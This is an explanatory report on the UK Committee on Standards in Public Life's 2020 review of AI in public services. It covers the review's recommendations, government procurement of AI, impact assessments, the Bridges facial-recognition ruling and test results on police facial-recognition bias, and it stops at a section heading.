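# Lord Evans's 2020 report on AI and public standards: its advice to public bodies and AI suppliers

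## The report, its authors and the organisations it addresses

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, published by the Committee on Standards in Public Life on 10 February 2020, reviews how British public services can adopt AI without lowering the ethical standards the public expects of them. Some of its 15 recommendations are for government and regulators, and the rest are for the organisations that deliver services. The Committee used the term AI loosely, for anything from automated data analysis to complex neural networks, but focused on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. It excluded general questions of privacy as outside its remit.

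### The Committee, its chair and the Nolan Principles

The Committee was a standing advisory body that the Prime Minister set up in October 1994 to examine the conduct of people in public office. It reported to the Prime Minister, who appointed its members, and it could not investigate individual cases or compel anyone to follow its advice. In 2013 the government confirmed that its remit covered everyone involved in delivering public services, including private contractors.

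Lord Evans of Weardale chaired the review. In an interview with the Lord Speaker (UK Parliament, *Lord Evans of Weardale*, 2024), he said he had studied classics at Bristol and then spent 33 years in MI5, the domestic security service, eventually becoming its Director General.

The standards are the seven Nolan Principles from the Committee's first report: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. They apply to ministers, civil servants, councillors, police officers, NHS staff and private firms delivering public services. The Committee found that AI gave no reason to rewrite the principles but put particular strain on three of them. Openness means deciding transparently and withholding information only for clear and lawful reasons. Accountability means answering to the public for decisions and submitting to scrutiny. Objectivity means deciding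 fairly and on merit, with the best evidence and without bias.

### Evidence and findings

The Committee and its staff held 50 meetings and calls with individual stakeholders and three roundtables in London. They received about 20 written submissions (the report's appendix gives 19 in one place and 20 in another). The polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,016 adults in Great Britain for the Committee in June 2019, and there were two focus groups, one of members of the public and one of front-line officials. The Committee held no formal public consultation. Most of the listed contributors are academics, regulators, officials and campaigners. The list includes few technology firms, among them Accenture, SAS Institute, Rainbird and Ditto AI, so the advice about suppliers is based on rather little testimony from suppliers.

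How comfortable survey respondents were with AI depended heavily on what it was used for. While 64% were comfortable with AI identifying fraud in immigration checks, only 22% were comfortable with it evaluating whether to release a prisoner. Asked what would make them more comfortable, 69% chose a human operator with the final say, 66% chose a right of appeal to a human specialist, and only 36% chose approval by a government ethics regulator.

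The Committee said that government was failing on openness. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's own advisory body on data and AI, told the Committee that it knew of no organisation with systematic knowledge of where the public sector used automated decision-making tools. Most of what anyone knew came from journalists and academics, who relied on information requests and badly formatted procurement records.

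The Committee worried that AI could weaken accountability by obscuring which part of an organisation is responsible for a system, which official made a decision, and the reasons for that decision. It thought it was too early to judge how well public bodies were coping, partly because most of the systems it saw were still in development or at proof-of-concept stage. It also thought fears of "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, might be overstated.

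The report's concern about objectivity was data bias, meaning flaws or historic unfairness in data that lead a system to treat some groups worse than others. For instance, a skin-cancer tool trained only on images of white skin will be less accurate for everybody else, even if nobody involved was prejudiced.

### The 15 recommendations

| No. | Addressed to | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government | Clarify which ethical principles govern public-sector AI; make guidance easier to use |
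| 2 | All public sector organisations | Before deployment, publish a statement of how the use of AI complies with the law |
| 3 | Equality and Human Rights Commission (the equality regulator) | Write guidance on AI and the Equality Act 2010 |
| 4 | Government and existing regulators | Create no AI regulator; have a central body advise existing ones |
| 5 | Government | Write ethical standards into tenders and contracts |
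| 6 | Crown Commercial Service (a central purchasing agency) | Give buyers tools for finding AI products that meet their ethical requirements |
| 7 | Government | Make AI impact assessments compulsory and public |
| 8 | Government | Set guidelines on what public bodies disclose about their AI |
| 9 | Providers, public and private | Assess risks to public standards at the design stage and after substantial changes; design to reduce them |
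| 10 | Providers, public and private | Tackle bias by taking account of the population's full diversity |
| 11 | Providers, public and private | Allocate and document responsibility; let operators exercise it meaningfully |
| 12 | Providers, public and private | Monitor and evaluate systems |
| 13 | Providers, public and private | Set up oversight that allows proper scrutiny |
| 14 | Providers, public and private | Tell citizens how to appeal against automated and AI-assisted decisions |
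| 15 | Providers, public and private | Train staff who work with AI continuously |

In recommendation 14, an automated decision is one that a system makes with no meaningful human involvement. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes, relying in part on the system's output. Recommendation 2 is an odd fit for the first group because it applies to every public body, and the Committee extended it to all providers in its chapter on public bodies.

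All 15 recommendations are advice. The word "must" appears in recommendations 10 and 14, but it has no legal force there. The Committee on Standards in Public Life wrote in a blog post on the day of publication, *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), that it was not calling for a change in the law. It considered data protection and equality legislation a sound basis, though public bodies needed guidance on how the Equality Act applied to AI. A provider that ignores the recommendations therefore breaks no rule unless another law requires the same thing. The impact assessments in recommendation 7 would become compulsory only if government chose to impose them.

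### Providers and suppliers

The Committee uses "provider" for any organisation that delivers a public service to citizens, and "supplier" for one that sells an AI system or service to a provider. If a council buys software to score benefit claims, the council is the provider and the software firm is its supplier. If the council instead hires a company to run the whole benefits service, that company is also a provider, and recommendations 9 to 15 apply to it in full. The Committee had argued in 2014 and 2018 that the Nolan Principles bind private providers. In 2020 it added that private providers cannot delegate responsibility for standards to public bodies, and that public authorities cannot outsource their risk to suppliers.

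The software firm in the first case is harder to reach because recommendations 9 to 15 do not mention firms that only sell systems. Recommendations 5 and 6 affect it indirectly, through the conditions on which public bodies buy. In an article for the magazine *Civil Service World* on the day the report was published, Evans (2020) wrote that technology firms needed to know the standards expected of them so that they could design to meet those standards from the start.

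In one sentence in section 5.5.1 of the report, the Committee addresses such firms more directly. It asks "private sector providers" to make sure that any system they build meets the public authority's requirements for human responsibility. The wording blurs the Committee's own distinction, since building systems is what suppliers do. The request applies only where the authority has set such requirements, so the report gives a supplier very little to comply with if its customer sets none.

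### The risk-management premise

In all seven recommendations to providers, the Committee assumed that AI needs no new kind of governance. It wrote that public standards "can be upheld with a traditional risk management approach". It reasoned that public bodies should already have frameworks for identifying, assessing and reducing risks and for settling who is responsible for decisions, and that outside bodies already scrutinise them. Public bodies could add AI risks to the same frameworks, as Singapore's data protection authority had proposed in January 2019, so the change "should not be a huge step". Evans called risk management "something the civil service is well versed in".

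This works only if the frameworks exist and function. The Committee said that public bodies should have them but did not test whether they did. Officials must also be able to learn enough about a system to rate its risks. On this point, the Committee relied on contributors who said that most public-sector systems would process simple, readable data such as demographic records, for which an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one. It also heard that neural networks, whose logic is hard to follow, were unlikely to be used in the public sector in the near future.

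That forecast became outdated. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are neural networks. Local Government Lawyer reported that ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within two months of its release. The Ministry of Defence later told the Committee that some of its teams had permission to use large language models for specific tasks.

In August 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life made a submission on language models to a House of Lords inquiry. It accepted that its evidence predated their widespread use and might no longer be comprehensive, and said that further work might lead it to modify its recommendations. Yet it also repeated that "there is nothing inherently new about the governance needed for AI", which is hard to reconcile with those caveats because it rests on the same evidence. The Committee added that most regulators lacked the expertise and resources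 to respond to generative AI, and that the functions of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it had wanted to advise them, remained unclear.

The premise came up again on 21 March 2024, when the Committee, by then chaired by Doug Chalmers, held a seminar with regulators, officials and academics. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's summary note, *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024), does not attribute the views in it to anyone, and they are not the Committee's position. Some of the discussion supported the premise. Participants thought that public bodies had neglected tools they already had, such as risk assessments and audits, often because staff did not know about them.

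One participant suggested that government did not know all the ways it and its suppliers were using AI, since products may arrive with AI already built in. A public body cannot put a risk on its register if it does not know the system is there. Some participants expected bias in generative systems to become harder to trace, though others were more optimistic. Another concern was that staff who no longer do a task by hand lose the ability to notice when the machine gets it wrong. The note leaves open what safeguards might be needed "in addition to our usual processes".

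The Committee never withdrew its premise that traditional approaches were sufficient, but it did soften it. By March 2024 it was writing that the evidence it took in 2019 had "suggested" this. The procedural part seems sound to me. Identifying harms, naming a responsible person and checking results make as much sense for a language model as for a spreadsheet. But the claim that these steps are enough still rests on the 2019 evidence, which was about simpler systems.

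### The follow-up

The government replied on 19 May 2021, fifteen months after publication, and the minister cited the pandemic as the reason for the delay. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021) covers only recommendations 1 to 8, though its copy of recommendation 8 runs on into the heading that introduces the next seven. Recommendations 9 to 15 were meant for all providers, including government departments, though it is understandable that a single department would not answer for every provider in the country.

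The Committee therefore asked providers directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Report Follow Up*, sent on 4 July 2023, Evans (2023) put nine questions to 31 organisations: government departments, a selection of councils and police forces, and NHS England. They had until 15 September to reply. The first question was whether the organisation used AI to aid decision-making. Those that did not could send a nil return and skip the other eight, which followed the recommendations on legality, assessment, bias, responsibility, monitoring, oversight, appeal and training.

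Thirteen organisations (42%) replied. Nine were central government departments and agencies, two were councils (Birmingham and Cornwall) and two were police forces (West Midlands and Kent). NHS England was not among the thirteen. One reply was a nil return. The Committee had not sent the questions to any private providers, although it had addressed the recommendations to them too. A parallel survey of regulators had a slightly higher response rate, with 25 replies from 49.

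The Committee on Standards in Public Life published the results in March 2024 in a progress update, its second paper titled *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*. The update summarises what the organisations said about themselves and states that it is "not an assessment of the current AI policy framework". The answers are useful as examples of what some bodies were doing or planning. They cannot show how far providers in general had followed the advice, because 18 of the 31 organisations did not reply and the Committee did not set out to check the answers it received.

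Evans's easily found statements on AI in public services all date from his time as chair. They are the February 2020 article, the July 2023 letter and a blog post on ChatGPT. According to Local Government Lawyer, he warned in the blog post that regulators needed to act quickly to keep up. In the September 2024 interview, he said he contributed expertise in national security and intelligence to the House of Lords.

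The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the Committee on 13 October 2025, with Chalmers as chair (Committee on Standards in Public Life, *Moving to the Ethics and Integrity Commission*, 2025). The Commission is also advisory and cannot investigate individual cases, but it can still hold inquiries into topical subjects. In a statement of July 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government promised to respond to all the Commission's reports in a reasonable time. The Committee had no such assurance, and in 2020 it was still waiting for a formal response to its 2018 report on private providers.

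The new Commission's first major project is a report on how public bodies can write and enforce codes of ethics, which a bill before Parliament would oblige them to adopt. Keir Starmer directed the Commission to write it when he was Prime Minister. The project is not about AI, and Markson (2026) does not mention AI when describing the terms of reference in *Ethics watchdog to help public bodies develop culture of 'everyday selflessness'*. The Commission intends to deliver the report in 2027.

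## Conditions for buying AI from private suppliers

The Committee on Standards in Public Life tried to reach firms that only sell AI to public bodies mainly through recommendations 5 and 6. In recommendation 5, it asked government to use its purchasing power to make private developers address public standards. It wanted buyers to consider ethics early in a purchase and write it into tenders and contracts. In recommendation 6, it asked the government's purchasing agency, the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), for practical tools to help buyers find suitable AI products.

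The Committee expected most public bodies to have outside firms build and manage their AI. Officials and private service providers both told it that tenders and contracts did not usually cover ethics, and that project teams often considered ethics midway through development, if at all. Ian O'Gara of the consultancy Accenture said ethical standards were "definitely not part of the procurement process". The Committee did not count contracts to check these accounts.

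The agency's Digital Marketplace, an online catalogue, handled about 25% of the public sector's purchases of common technology goods and services. To advertise there, a firm only had to fill in a tick-box questionnaire that did not cover managing standards. The Committee suggested classifying AI products by features such as explainability, and cited Canada's register of responsible AI companies as an example of what a marketplace could offer.

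### The stages of a purchase

The Committee wanted buyers to consider ethics from planning through to contract management, but it wrote only a few sentences about these stages. Much of the detail is in the UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), which the Office for AI and its partners published that June for central departments, though other public bodies may follow them too. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport later presented the guidelines as part of its answer to recommendations 5 and 6. It also traced them to a 2018 agreement with the World Economic Forum, which predates the Committee's report.

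For example, a council that wants software to score benefit claims for risk of fraud would examine its own data for gaps and bias, and make a first assessment of the harm the system could do, before approaching suppliers. Its specification would describe the problem and the results it needs, and leave suppliers to propose the technology. The council can still require explanations without prescribing the type of model, by stating what a caseworker or claimant must be able to find out about a score.

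In the tender, the council asks bidders how their model selects its variables, what its limitations are and where its training data came from. It can also require an independent audit. According to the guidelines, buyers should not expect a fully detailed plan at this point, because the system will change as the supplier develops it.

The Committee wanted buyers to give ethics "an appropriate weighting" when scoring bids, so that firms with a commitment to it would gain an advantage. It did not suggest a figure, although the weighting can decide which bid wins. If ethics carries 10 of 100 marks, a bidder that earns nine of them leads one that earns three by six marks, enough to overturn a five-mark lead on price. If ethics carries only two marks, answers of the same quality are 1.2 marks apart and the cheaper bid wins. A high weight could also reward good writing, which may be why the guidelines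 tell buyers to look for examples of a supplier applying its ethics policy.

The contract then makes the winning bid's promises binding. Under the guidelines, the buyer writes relevant codes and standards into the terms, settles who will own any new intellectual property and allocates liability. The public body is responsible for how it uses the system, while the supplier may need to take responsibility for technical quality and security. During the contract, both sides keep testing the model, log changes, train staff and prepare for the system's retirement. The Committee added that government should also set out its ethical expectations when it extends a contract, which lets buyers add them to agreements that began without any.

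### Why explainability has to come early

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system reached its output. The supplier largely determines explainability when choosing the type of model and what the system will record. Adding it later may mean rebuilding the product, when the buyer has signed the contract and has little bargaining power left.

AI developers told the Committee that they could often make their products more explainable but that public-sector buyers rarely asked them to. The developers had an interest in blaming their customers, but the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had reached a similar view through its own dealings with industry. It told the Committee that suppliers could build in some explainability if the buyer made it a priority from the start. The Committee accepted that this could raise the cost of a system.

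All of this evidence dates from 2019, and a buyer's questions are harder to answer when the supplier has built its product on another company's model. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that some respondents to a later consultation said organisations buying ready-made models or AI services often cannot see the vendor's training data or internal processes. A supplier that relies on another company's model may have the same problem. Asking early at least lets the buyer find this out before it pays.

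### Commercial confidentiality and freedom of information

Some contributors told the Committee that the "commercial black box", a supplier's refusal to reveal how its system works, obstructed transparency more than technical complexity did. Suppliers have a reasonable case for secrecy, since their methods and training data may be expensive to produce and easy for a rival to copy, and one customer's disclosure could destroy their value in every other sale. The Committee thought that publishing source code might be neither necessary nor desirable, but it was concerned that trade secrecy would keep public bodies from obtaining explanations and auditing the systems they used.

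Marion Oswald, a legal academic then at the University of Winchester, argued that public bodies should not accept confidentiality as an insurmountable barrier to appropriate access to a tool and its workings, particularly where the tool affects fundamental rights. She proposed that contracts give the public body access rights as standard and provide for source-code escrow, in which a third party holds the code and releases it in agreed circumstances. The Committee quoted her proposal but did not include escrow or access rights in recommendation 5. Escrow would do little to reveal bias from the training data unless the data were deposited too.

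The public has weaker rights to information than the buyer. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds, but the Committee noted in 2020 that this right did not extend to private providers of public services. In 2018 it had recommended that government consult on extending the Act to cover information these providers hold about how they perform public contracts. The Committee wrote that the growth of AI made this more urgent, but it did not include the idea among the 2020 report's 15 recommendations, and the government's 2021 response does not mention it. A contract can partly fill the gap. If a council obtains a supplier's test results, the public can ask for them because the council now holds them, although the supplier may still object to their release.

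### Bridges v South Wales Police

In August 2020, six months after the Committee wrote that public authorities cannot outsource their risk to suppliers, the Court of Appeal considered a police force's reliance on a supplier's assurances. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), it ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist. The force had licensed the software, NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC.

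Edward Bridges, the claimant, argued among other things that the force had never done enough to find out whether NeoFace Watch was biased, though he did not allege that it was. This argument relied on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. Under that duty, a public authority must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, which includes making reasonable enquiries about effects it does not yet know.

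The force carried out an initial equality assessment in April 2017 but no further one. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence that facial recognition can be less accurate for groups poorly represented in its training data. He said the force did not appear to know what was in the data, so it could not easily establish whether the software was biased.

Paul Roberts, a manager in the NEC group, replied that the precise make-up, scale and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. But he said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities, and that NEC had gone to considerable cost to make it representative. Jain answered that nobody could confirm a lack of bias from these assurances. The judges declined to decide between the two men, but noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement in response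 to the lawsuit, not to fulfil its duty.

The court found that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The judges wrote that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not enable the force to fulfil its own "non-delegable" duty. They rejected the defence that officers checked every match before acting, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces. They found an officer's review of past alerts insufficient because it left out everyone who had passed the cameras without triggering one. The fact that this was a trial did not excuse the force.

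*Bridges* confirms the Committee's principle for one legal duty, but it does not make authorities liable for every fault in bought software. The judges made no finding that NeoFace Watch was biased, and they granted only a declaration, which did not oblige NEC to disclose anything. They said the duty "does not require the impossible", but did not specify how much testing would be enough. Their reference to independent verification suggests a compromise on trade secrets, in which an outside expert tests the product in confidence and gives the buyer the results. A buyer that wants this should make it a condition of the contract, because the supplier has less reason to agree after the sale.

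### The purchasing system and the missing tools

CCS took up recommendation 6 within weeks. In March 2020 it opened a purchasing arrangement for automation software that required firms offering AI to declare that they would follow ethical guidelines, according to UKAuthority's *CCS launches Automation Marketplace*.

A dynamic purchasing system dedicated to AI followed later that year. Suppliers can join its list at any time if they meet the entry conditions, and buyers filter the list and invite the matching firms to bid. In 2021 the government dated the launch to September 2020, but CCS later gave December. September is more likely, since O'Connell (2020), in *Methods BDT and Methods Analytics appointed*, announced on 8 October that two suppliers had joined the system, which was already live.

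The government said that suppliers had to meet a baseline ethical standard to join the purchasing system. The Crown Commercial Service's *Data Ethics Letter of Understanding* (2020), one of the system's documents, cites the Committee's report as a basis for its purpose. It lists what suppliers should be able to describe or demonstrate, including explanations that non-experts can understand, measures against bias and the diversity of their development teams. A supplier that signs the letter agrees to bid only where it is willing to deliver both the ethical and the technical sides of a tender, but this applies only "where a Buyer has stated that there is an ethical dimension". If the buyer states none, the supplier is bound mostly by a general undertaking to keep meeting government standards. Buyers may ask for evidence when they award a contract, but the letter does not oblige them to.

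This was better than a questionnaire that left standards out, but it did not help buyers tell one product from another. Simon Tse, the agency's chief executive, answered the Committee's follow-up questions in November 2023, in a letter that appears with DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024). Tse called the new baseline a step forward but added that more could be done to help public bodies find suitable AI products, "which has not been done". The passage refers to "our report", so the agency seems to have reused the Committee's wording. The agency did not dispute the criticism, and it promised guidance for AI buyers. The Committee's March 2024 progress update reported the baseline standard under recommendation 6 but left out the shortfall.

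The Crown Commercial Service did produce the guidance. Its *Buyer's Guidance* is undated but cites a policy note from 2024. It is short, repeats many of the 2020 guidelines' headings as prompts, and links to other advice, including a data ethics checklist for suppliers. It can help an official draft requirements, but it does not help them find out which products on the list meet those requirements, which was the purpose of recommendation 6.

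The system had grown to 598 suppliers by May 2026, about 85% of them small or medium-sized, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises a DSIT letter. The Government Commercial Agency, which replaced CCS in April 2026, gives the system's closing date as February 2029 on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. The page advertises shortlisting by quality, price and "cultural fit" but does not mention explainability.

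### The abandoned requirement for suppliers

In February 2024 the government came close to imposing the compulsory condition that recommendation 5 implied. DSIT announced AI Management Essentials, a scheme that would set a minimum standard of good practice for firms selling AI, and said it would consult on making the scheme mandatory in public procurement. The draft was a self-assessment questionnaire about how a firm manages AI. It did not evaluate products, so South Wales Police could not have used a completed form to find out whether its software was biased.

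DSIT consulted from November 2024 to January 2025 and analysed 65 responses. An overwhelming majority agreed that requiring the questionnaire would give firms a strong incentive to adopt good practices. Most also acknowledged that it could harm competition, because small firms have less time and expertise for compliance and might stop bidding. Many thought government could reduce this problem by phasing in the requirement, or by varying it by firm size or contract value. Respondents also pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers.

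In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool and "therefore will not be making it a requirement", because it had concluded that a single questionnaire could not suit firms of every size and role. It plans simpler guidance for small firms that use AI. The cost objection deserves weight because many of the listed suppliers are small. But DSIT did not estimate the cost in its response, and the tiered version that respondents suggested would have met much of the objection. An earlier attempt at replacement guidance, "AI Govern", was due in September 2025 according to a contract notice from DSIT (2025), but DSIT did not mention it in its February 2026 response.

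### What binds buyers in 2026

*PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note, is now the UK government's main instruction on AI in tenders. It applies to central departments, their agencies and other national public bodies, and councils and police forces may choose to follow it. It offers sample questions for bidders about whether they used AI to write their tender and whether their service contains AI. The second question could reveal AI systems that a public body did not know it was buying. Buyers do not have to use the sample questions and should not score the answers, so a firm gains no marks from them for having a more explainable or better-tested product. Buyers can, however, write and score their own questions.

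The Procurement Act 2023 applies to purchases that began on or after 24 February 2025. It is general procurement law, and DWF's *UK Government announces public procurement reform following consultation* says it covers about £385 billion of spending a year. The policy note's wording suggests that the Act may not cover contracts from purchasing systems set up under earlier law, which would include the 2020 purchasing system for AI. The government still wants to use its purchasing power to shape markets, but the reforms DWF describes focus on British industry, jobs, skills, smaller firms and social enterprises.

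Buyers also have little standard wording to work from. Neither the 2020 guidelines, the agency's buyer guidance nor the policy note supplies model clauses on explanations, bias testing or access to training data, though the AI purchasing system has its own intellectual property terms. Australia, by contrast, has model clauses that include requirements for sellers to get the buyer's approval before using AI in a service, check the accuracy of its outputs and keep detailed records, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327*. Clauses like these would save each council from negotiating its own and let suppliers prepare for one set of demands.

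Councils would benefit from this help. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, analysed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation on buying AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI* reports that the institute found them not clear enough about how to apply fairness, define public benefit or make AI understandable to the people it affects. TransportXtra's *AI experts call for national guidance on local authority procurement* reports that the institute also found that suppliers know much more than councils about what AI does, which makes suppliers' claims hard to assess, and that a few large firms hold excessive power in the market. This weakens the premise of recommendation 5, because a single council has rather little purchasing power when facing a large software company, even though government as a whole may have a great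 deal.

In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee urged ministers to set out a clear strategy for buying AI and give procurement teams digital expertise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Public Accounts Committee issued report on use of AI in government* (2025). Beyond the Vote reported that DSIT later moved its deadline for the work on AI procurement from January to September 2026. The suppliers' trade association, techUK, also described gaps in expertise after a workshop with AI vendors and procurement staff in March 2026. It wrote that buyers often lack the tools, training or authority to evaluate AI well, and that questions about liability, transparency and data ownership were "going unanswered in vendor conversations every day".

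## Assessing systems before use and monitoring them afterwards

A contract can oblige a supplier to test its product, but the public service provider still has to decide what to test for and what result would be good enough. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's four recommendations on this make most sense as one continuing check. Under recommendation 7, government would require public bodies to carry out and publish impact assessments, which are structured reviews of the harm a system could do and how its design will reduce that harm. Under recommendation 9, providers should assess a system while designing it and review it again after every substantial change. They should also tackle bias (recommendation 10) and keep monitoring the system once it is in use (recommendation 12).

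### The three conditions for an impact assessment

The Committee wanted the assessment to be compulsory before public bodies deployed any machine learning system. It had heard that they too often treated assessments as a formality for projects they had already approved. It also wanted someone outside the body seeking the system to set the questions, since departments would otherwise "mark their own homework", as one expert put it. Public bodies would have to publish the results, including what they had done to reduce the risks.

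The second condition is more limited than it looks because a department would still answer the questions about its own system, with the same motive to answer favourably. Publication is the main check on that, so the second condition is much less useful without the third.

Public bodies already used data protection impact assessments, which examine the risks to people from the use of their personal data, and equality impact assessments, which examine the effects on groups that equality law protects. Contributors thought that neither covered all the relevant public standards, and they warned against using the data protection form as a substitute for an ethical review. A council could complete both for a benefit-scoring system without deciding which official is accountable for its mistakes. The Committee accepted that a third form would add to officials' paperwork and suggested building the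 new questions into the data protection assessment.

### The Canadian and Turing models

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an electronic questionnaire that the Canadian government made mandatory for automated decision systems. Its fixed questions cover social, environmental and human rights effects, data quality and human responsibility. One question is whether the department will have documented processes for testing its data for bias. The tool calculates a risk score from the answers, and higher scores bring stricter conditions.

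The Stakeholder Impact Assessment from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has open-ended questions, and public bodies can add their own. One question is whether the outcome a system optimises for is a fair and widely acceptable definition of the goal. Answering it could expose a serious flaw in a council's fraud model. If the model learns from past investigations, it predicts whom the council used to investigate, and those may not be the people who committed fraud. A council could truthfully answer on the Canadian questionnaire that it has a process for testing data and still miss this flaw.

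Fixed questions make systems comparable and stop departments from leaving out awkward questions. Several contributors praised Canada's scheme as an overall framework, though the Committee called the approach "box-ticking". The Committee took from the Turing model the idea of assessing a system when a team defines the problem, again before the team introduces the system, and again after deployment, but it rejected letting public bodies write their own questions. It did not draft a combined form or say who should write one.

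### When to redesign, stop or look again

Public bodies first have to decide whether to use AI at all. The Committee wanted them to show that a system would improve on current practice and that any effect on individuals would be necessary and proportionate. It agreed with contributors who said officials should be prepared to abandon experimental AI with no clear public benefit.

If the assessment finds a risk, the project team should change the design. A team worried about bias might broaden its data, and one worried about accountability might give officials an active part in each decision. The Committee thought it acceptable to automate text reminders about council tax but not decisions to grant or deny parole. If the risk stays high after these changes, the provider should restrict how it uses the system or abandon it, even if it has already spent a lot of money on it.

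Broader data reduces only some kinds of bias. More images of dark skin should help a skin-cancer tool that was trained on too few of them. But if officials wrongly suspected one group of claimants more than others, a fraud model trained on more of those officials' case files will reproduce their bias. In Recommendation 10, the Committee does not distinguish between these cases. It asks providers to take account of "a diverse range of behaviours, backgrounds and points of view", which it applied to the workforce as well as the data. A diverse team may be more likely to think of a problem, but it still has to measure the system's errors to find out whether the problem is real.

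The Committee wanted a new review after each substantial change to the design, but it did not define "substantial". A supplier's update to a model could qualify, or a change to the score at which a system flags somebody. That score can matter a great deal in facial recognition.

### What government requires

In its 2021 reply, the government did not adopt the three conditions. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport pointed instead to its updated Data Ethics Framework, a set of questions for teams to answer throughout a project. Teams score themselves, and a low score signals that they need more work or guidance. The department did not propose requiring teams to complete the framework or publish their answers. It also noted that the UK had signed an international statement supporting impact assessments for public-sector AI, "made transparent wherever possible".

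Public bodies' duties come mainly from general law. Data protection law requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, but it does not require the body to publish the assessment. The public sector equality duty, which South Wales Police breached in *Bridges*, also applies. Neither duty covers the full range of public standards the Committee had in mind. Government departments must also publish some information about their assessments under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's standard form for disclosing algorithmic tools.

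### Monitoring and the acceptable error rate

The Committee advised providers to retest their models periodically on different demographic groups. A provider does this by running cases with known answers through the system and calculating the error rates for each group. An overall accuracy figure can hide a large difference between groups, especially if the group with the worst results is small.

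Providers also need to check that a system is still doing the job they introduced it for. Some systems keep adjusting themselves to improve accuracy, and the Committee warned that these adjustments could distort the original goal. It also feared that users could corrupt a public body's advice chatbot, much as Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016.

In Recommendation 12, the Committee asked providers to make sure their systems "always operate as intended". No machine learning system is right every time, and in the preceding text the Committee told providers to decide what error rate they could accept, given the likelihood and severity of harm. The two statements are compatible only if operating "as intended" includes some amount of error. Providers should write down a limit for each kind of error before launch, because otherwise they can declare almost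 any result acceptable afterwards.

As an example of inaccuracy, the Committee cited the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, which "was said to be wrong 98% of the time". That figure was the share of alerts that pointed to the wrong person, not the share of scanned faces that the system misread. A fairly accurate system can produce a similar figure.

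Suppose a facial recognition system scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people. It detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 9 true alerts (10 × 0.9) and about 100 false ones (99,990 × 0.001), so about 92% of its alerts are wrong. If the same software scanned a crowd of the same size with 100 wanted people in it, it would produce 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 53% would be wrong. A police force therefore needs the error rate per face to judge the software, and the share of wrong alerts to know how far officers should trust each alert.

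The 0.1% in this example is the national limit. Essex Police (2026) say live facial recognition must produce fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. A force could stay just under that limit and still have most of its alerts be wrong.

### The test of the Police National Database

Most police searches with facial recognition happen after an incident. An officer uses an image of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, and the software compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, forces and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month against roughly 19 million images. The Home Office added facial recognition to the database in 2013, upgraded it in 2021 and commissioned the test in winter 2023.

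The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm, which the company Cognitec made. It photographed 401 volunteers and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 custody images, divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 searches for people in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not. When the laboratory asked only for the best match, the software returned the right person in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

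The differences between groups appeared in the searches for people who were not there. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. A false positive here is a search that returns at least one wrong person above the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these results:

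| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

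These rates are per search, so they cannot be compared with the rates per passing face in the earlier example. The people at risk are those in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble someone else. Most people wrongly matched belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search image.

The Home Office said that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gap between groups is large. At 0.8, searches for Black women produced false positives more than 200 times as often as searches for white people. If police use that threshold, the Home Office's description of the problem as affecting "a limited set of circumstances" seems too mild.

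The absolute rates may be quite different in practice. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, while CCTV images are often poor, and the real database is about 100 times larger. The laboratory also found that the ethnic balance of wrong matches can depend more on who police search for than on the algorithm's bias.

### Who chose the threshold

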